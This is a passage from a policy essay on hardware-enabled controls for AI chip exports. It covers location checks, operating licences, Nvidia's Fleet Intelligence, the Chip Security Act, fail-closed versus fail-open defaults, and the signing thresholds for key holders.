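Mistakes in hardware also last longer. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty in a day, but a control installed in millions of chips remains until someone updates them or their owners scrap them. A chip accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has cryptographically signed it, and a common security feature stops the chip from going back to an older version. After a repeal, a licensing check would therefore keep running until the manufacturer signed firmware without it. Adding a control later is hard too. *The Open-Weight Paradox*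 (2026) points out that existing chips could receive only part of the most ambitious proposed safeguards, so they would run for years with few guarantees or none.

### Location checks, operating licences and updatable rules

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip has left Singapore for Beijing, but not always to tell Singapore from the Malaysian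 data centres across the strait.

An operating licence controls whether the chip works at all. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for this idea, which two earlier research teams had proposed. The regulator signs a small file for one chip, containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic steps of a processor. The chip checks the signature, records the licence number and counts down the cycles as it works. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts unless it has another licence. The owner can request the file by email and load it by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week of continuous work at 1.7 billion cycles a second. At the same speed, a 90-day licence would need about 1.3 × 10^16 cycles.

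*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model or the exact number of operations. It could also block a run that would exceed the threshold. Owners would have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working.

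Regular updates are meant to keep the rules from becoming fixed, but they only require owners to install the current version. The people who write the rules could sign the same ones every three months without reconsidering them.

Of the three designs, only location checks are widely used. Petrie estimated in 2024 that operating licences could reach existing chips within a year through a firmware update, since public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 had the necessary security features. A version with stronger hardware protection would take two to four years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexible guarantees as conceptual and recommends working on licences in parallel. Some components exist in recent AI chips, which can encrypt their data and prove their identity to other machines.

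### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia will require the tool for "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. The company gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

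Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. So the customer supplies the evidence and the bureau checks it, while Nvidia controls the software and decides who must use it. Nvidia could drop the requirement if political pressure eased, since no law obliges it to continue.

The Chip Security Act would write location checks or similar measures into law. Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have ordered a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could have included disabling them. A House committee approved its own version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

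The U.S. House of Representatives has published a milder text, which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June 2026. It would give the commerce secretary a year to issue a final rule and a choice of methods, including on-site audits, company attestations and location signals. The bill does not direct the secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not forbid one. It also leaves the department's other powers intact, so a later secretary could try to impose a kill switch under the 2018 export control law.

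Huizenga's text would give the secretary most of the power. The secretary would have to consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments but would not need their consent. The secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

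The bill has no expiry date. The secretary would have to assess possible improvements within two years, and then every year for three more. After about five years, the requirement would continue but the secretary would no longer have to assess how to improve it.

Officials also rely on the industry to tell them what is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, but its announcement two weeks later makes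 the association's objection hard to defend.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the House committee's version of the bill for its long deadlines and its reference to "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors' use of unannounced visits supports the criticism of the audits. As of 5 December, the wording that would go into the defence bill was not yet public.

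### What happens on day 45

Under Huizenga's text, a failed location check might lead to a report but would not stop the chip. Operating licences require a decision about what the chip does if no new licence arrives. It can fail closed, meaning it stops or slows down, or fail open, meaning it keeps working without control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that chips fail closed, shutting down or running at reduced capacity until the operator obtains a new licence.

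Suppose that every chip has a 90-day licence, the regulator issues licences evenly over time, and the chips run constantly. If the law lapses and the regulator stops signing new licences, a share *t*/90 of the existing ones will have expired after *t* days.

| Days without renewal | Fail-closed fleet | Fail-open fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | One third of chips have stopped | One third are free of control |
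| 45 | Half have stopped | Half are free |
| 90 | All have stopped | All are free |

If the whole fleet earns *V* dollars a day, a fail-closed lapse costs its owners *Vt*²/180 in the first *t* days, up to day 90. At $100 million a day, the loss would be $500 million by day 30, about $1.1 billion by day 45 and $4.5 billion by day 90. These estimates are optimistic, because a training run that needs thousands of chips at once could fail long before half of them had stopped. The regulator should also spread each company's expiry dates evenly. Otherwise one company might lose the use of all its chips on the first day while its rival lost none until day 90.

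Under the fail-closed default, chips stop working if the regime lapses, so their owners will lobby hard for renewal. That helps a useful regime survive, but the threat of a shutdown also gives great leverage to anyone who can block renewal. If an objection like the one that ended the chemical security programme had begun to shut down data centres, other senators might have made major concessions to have it withdrawn.

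Under a fail-open default, an owner who dislikes the regime only has to wait for the controls to lapse. The public would bear the risk and probably would not notice. A lapse would also be hard to reverse, because an owner whose chips were no longer controlled would have little reason to accept new licences, especially if the owner was in another country. A fail-closed chip can restart when it gets a licence, but that would not undo the harm to a hospital that had lost its software for a month.

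Section 702, the American surveillance law, has been lapsed for almost six months. After a lapse that long, all the fail-closed chips would have been out of use for nearly three months.

If Congress abolished an abusive licensing agency, nobody would have authority to sign licences, and fail-closed chips would stop working, which would hurt the owners the repeal was meant to free. If the agency still held the keys, it might instead keep signing without legal authority, and owners would accept the licences because they needed them. The statute should therefore require the key holders to sign a permanent release after a repeal, and should say who takes over the keys until they do.

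Petrie's design would ideally let a chip store several licences in advance. A 180-day reserve would give Congress that long to settle a dispute before any chip stopped working. But it would also let a dangerous developer keep working for 180 days after the regulator stopped issuing licences, so protecting owners from political deadlock would also delay an emergency shutdown.

A better compromise is the "baseline ruleset" that Petrie and colleagues propose as a kind of bill of rights. A chip without a current licence could still work in a small cluster or run models the authorities had approved as safe. If the permitted work made up 80 percent of the fleet's value, the loss by day 90 in the example would fall from $4.5 billion to $900 million. Chip owners would still want renewal, but a senator would have less to bargain with.

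The baseline could become entrenched. Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably make owners update it, so a mistake might last as long as the chip. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later. The baseline should therefore start small, with old and well-understood models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers extending the existing rules during a deadlock instead. That would avoid both a shutdown and a loss of control, but it would favour whoever preferred the old rules.

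### Who holds the keys

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, proposed a way for the world to slow AI down in an emergency. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes cutting the available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies all signed an approval every week, and at least one of the three would have no military ties.

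Each set of signatures would cover every device, so the signers could not switch off one company and spare its rivals. This would protect against favouritism much better than Petrie's licences, which apply to individual chips. However, it would be useless for ordinary enforcement, because the signers could not stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone else.

Requiring all three signatures is risky. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not read the results of its election, because it needed keys from three trustees and one of them had lost his. It reran the election and changed its rule so that any two keys would be enough. Under Buterin's rule, a similar loss would stop the world's AI data centres within a week unless the other signers could quickly replace the key.

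*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) instead describes a system in which a set number of key holders from a larger group can give approval. The table compares three such rules, assuming that each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unable to sign and, separately, a 20 percent chance of joining a group that wants to misuse the system.

| Signatures needed | Too few holders able to sign | Colluders can force a change | Colluders can block all signatures |
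|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.8% | 49% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 15% |

Buterin's rule makes it hard to force a change but very easy to block approval, and blocking approval is a drastic act on fail-closed chips. No single signature threshold works well for every decision. With seven holders, renewing the current rules could take three signatures, while changing them would take five. The chance that too few holders could sign a renewal would then be about 1 in 5,600. But three holders could keep renewing an outdated rule, so after two years even an unchanged rule should need five signatures, and the chips should fall back to the baseline without them.

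The signers could also change the signing rule. *Technical Options* describes a design in which an update can alter how the chip accepts later updates, so a temporary majority could make its control permanent. Such a change should require six of the seven signatures and take effect only after a public delay.

As with the departments that review chip licences, these percentages apply only if the holders are independent. The American government's Clipper chip of 1993 encrypted phone calls but let investigators decode them, using keys split between two federal agencies. Both agencies were part of the executive branch and so not independent, and the split gave little protection against a president who wanted to misuse the keys. A researcher found a flaw in the design in 1994, few people bought the chip, and the government soon abandoned it.

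### When a state leaves

A rule that requires five of seven signatures still works if one government holding a key leaves the agreement, whereas under Buterin's rule one departing body could stop every chip. The remaining holders could refuse to approve the departing government's chips. That risk would discourage a sudden exit, but any country that foresaw it might refuse to buy the chips.

China has already shown this kind of distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing has since objected to the Chip Security Act and two related bills. China would be even less likely to accept an operating licence that only Washington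 could sign.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the controls. Their model suggests that the agreement would hold if leaving gave a country no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race, governments saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. As a rough check, if staying is worth 1 and both losing and a catastrophe are worth nothing, leaving at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as staying.

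The conditions are hard to meet. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent would do better by leaving the agreement (0.75 × 0.98 × 1.5 ≈ 1.10). Whether the agreement holds therefore depends on what governments believe about AI as well as on the strength of the hardware.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a weaker commitment that governments could begin with. Each would lock its own chips to an agreed rule for a fixed period and renew the lock well before it ended. If one government failed to renew on time, the others would have some warning while its chips were still locked. The holders of shared keys could offer similar protection by guaranteeing a departing country's licences for a notice period, perhaps 12 months.

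### Privacy, security and abuse

A location check need not reveal much. In one version, the chip measures the signal delay itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. But under the Chip Security Act, the secretary's record could show where every exported AI chip is and who uses it. That record would be valuable to spies and the companies' competitors. Congress could require the bureau to keep only a yes-or-no result for most chips and to collect details after a failed check.

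The security objection is stronger. Hostile governments and criminals could attack any mechanism that can disable a chip, and a flaw could affect a whole fleet at once. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design so that outsiders can examine it, and making the tamper response impossible to trigger remotely. Publication helps, but nobody has tested such a system against a determined government. That risk is a reason to start with location checks, because a flaw that produces false locations does much less damage than one that shuts down data centres.

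A government could also use operating licences as leverage over anyone who owns AI chips. Today, an administration can demand a concession before it approves an export. With a 90-day licence, it could make a new demand every three months, long after the buyer had paid. Petrie and colleagues reply that several major states would have to approve any rule, and that a system that only verifies claims gives governments no new coercive power. Requiring several states to approve is a safeguard only if they disagree on enough issues to check each other. Petrie and colleagues also underrate how much easier automatic records make surveillance, and how easily a later government could attach penalties to those records.

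For ordinary exports, a failed location check should lead to an inspection, not a shutdown. Operating licences might be worth the risk for very large clusters in countries with a serious smuggling problem, where the alternative is to refuse the sale. Even there, the licences should include a small baseline of permitted work, and no single government should control the rule for signing them. The Commerce Department could first try the licences on a few thousand new chips whose buyers agreed to the terms in advance.
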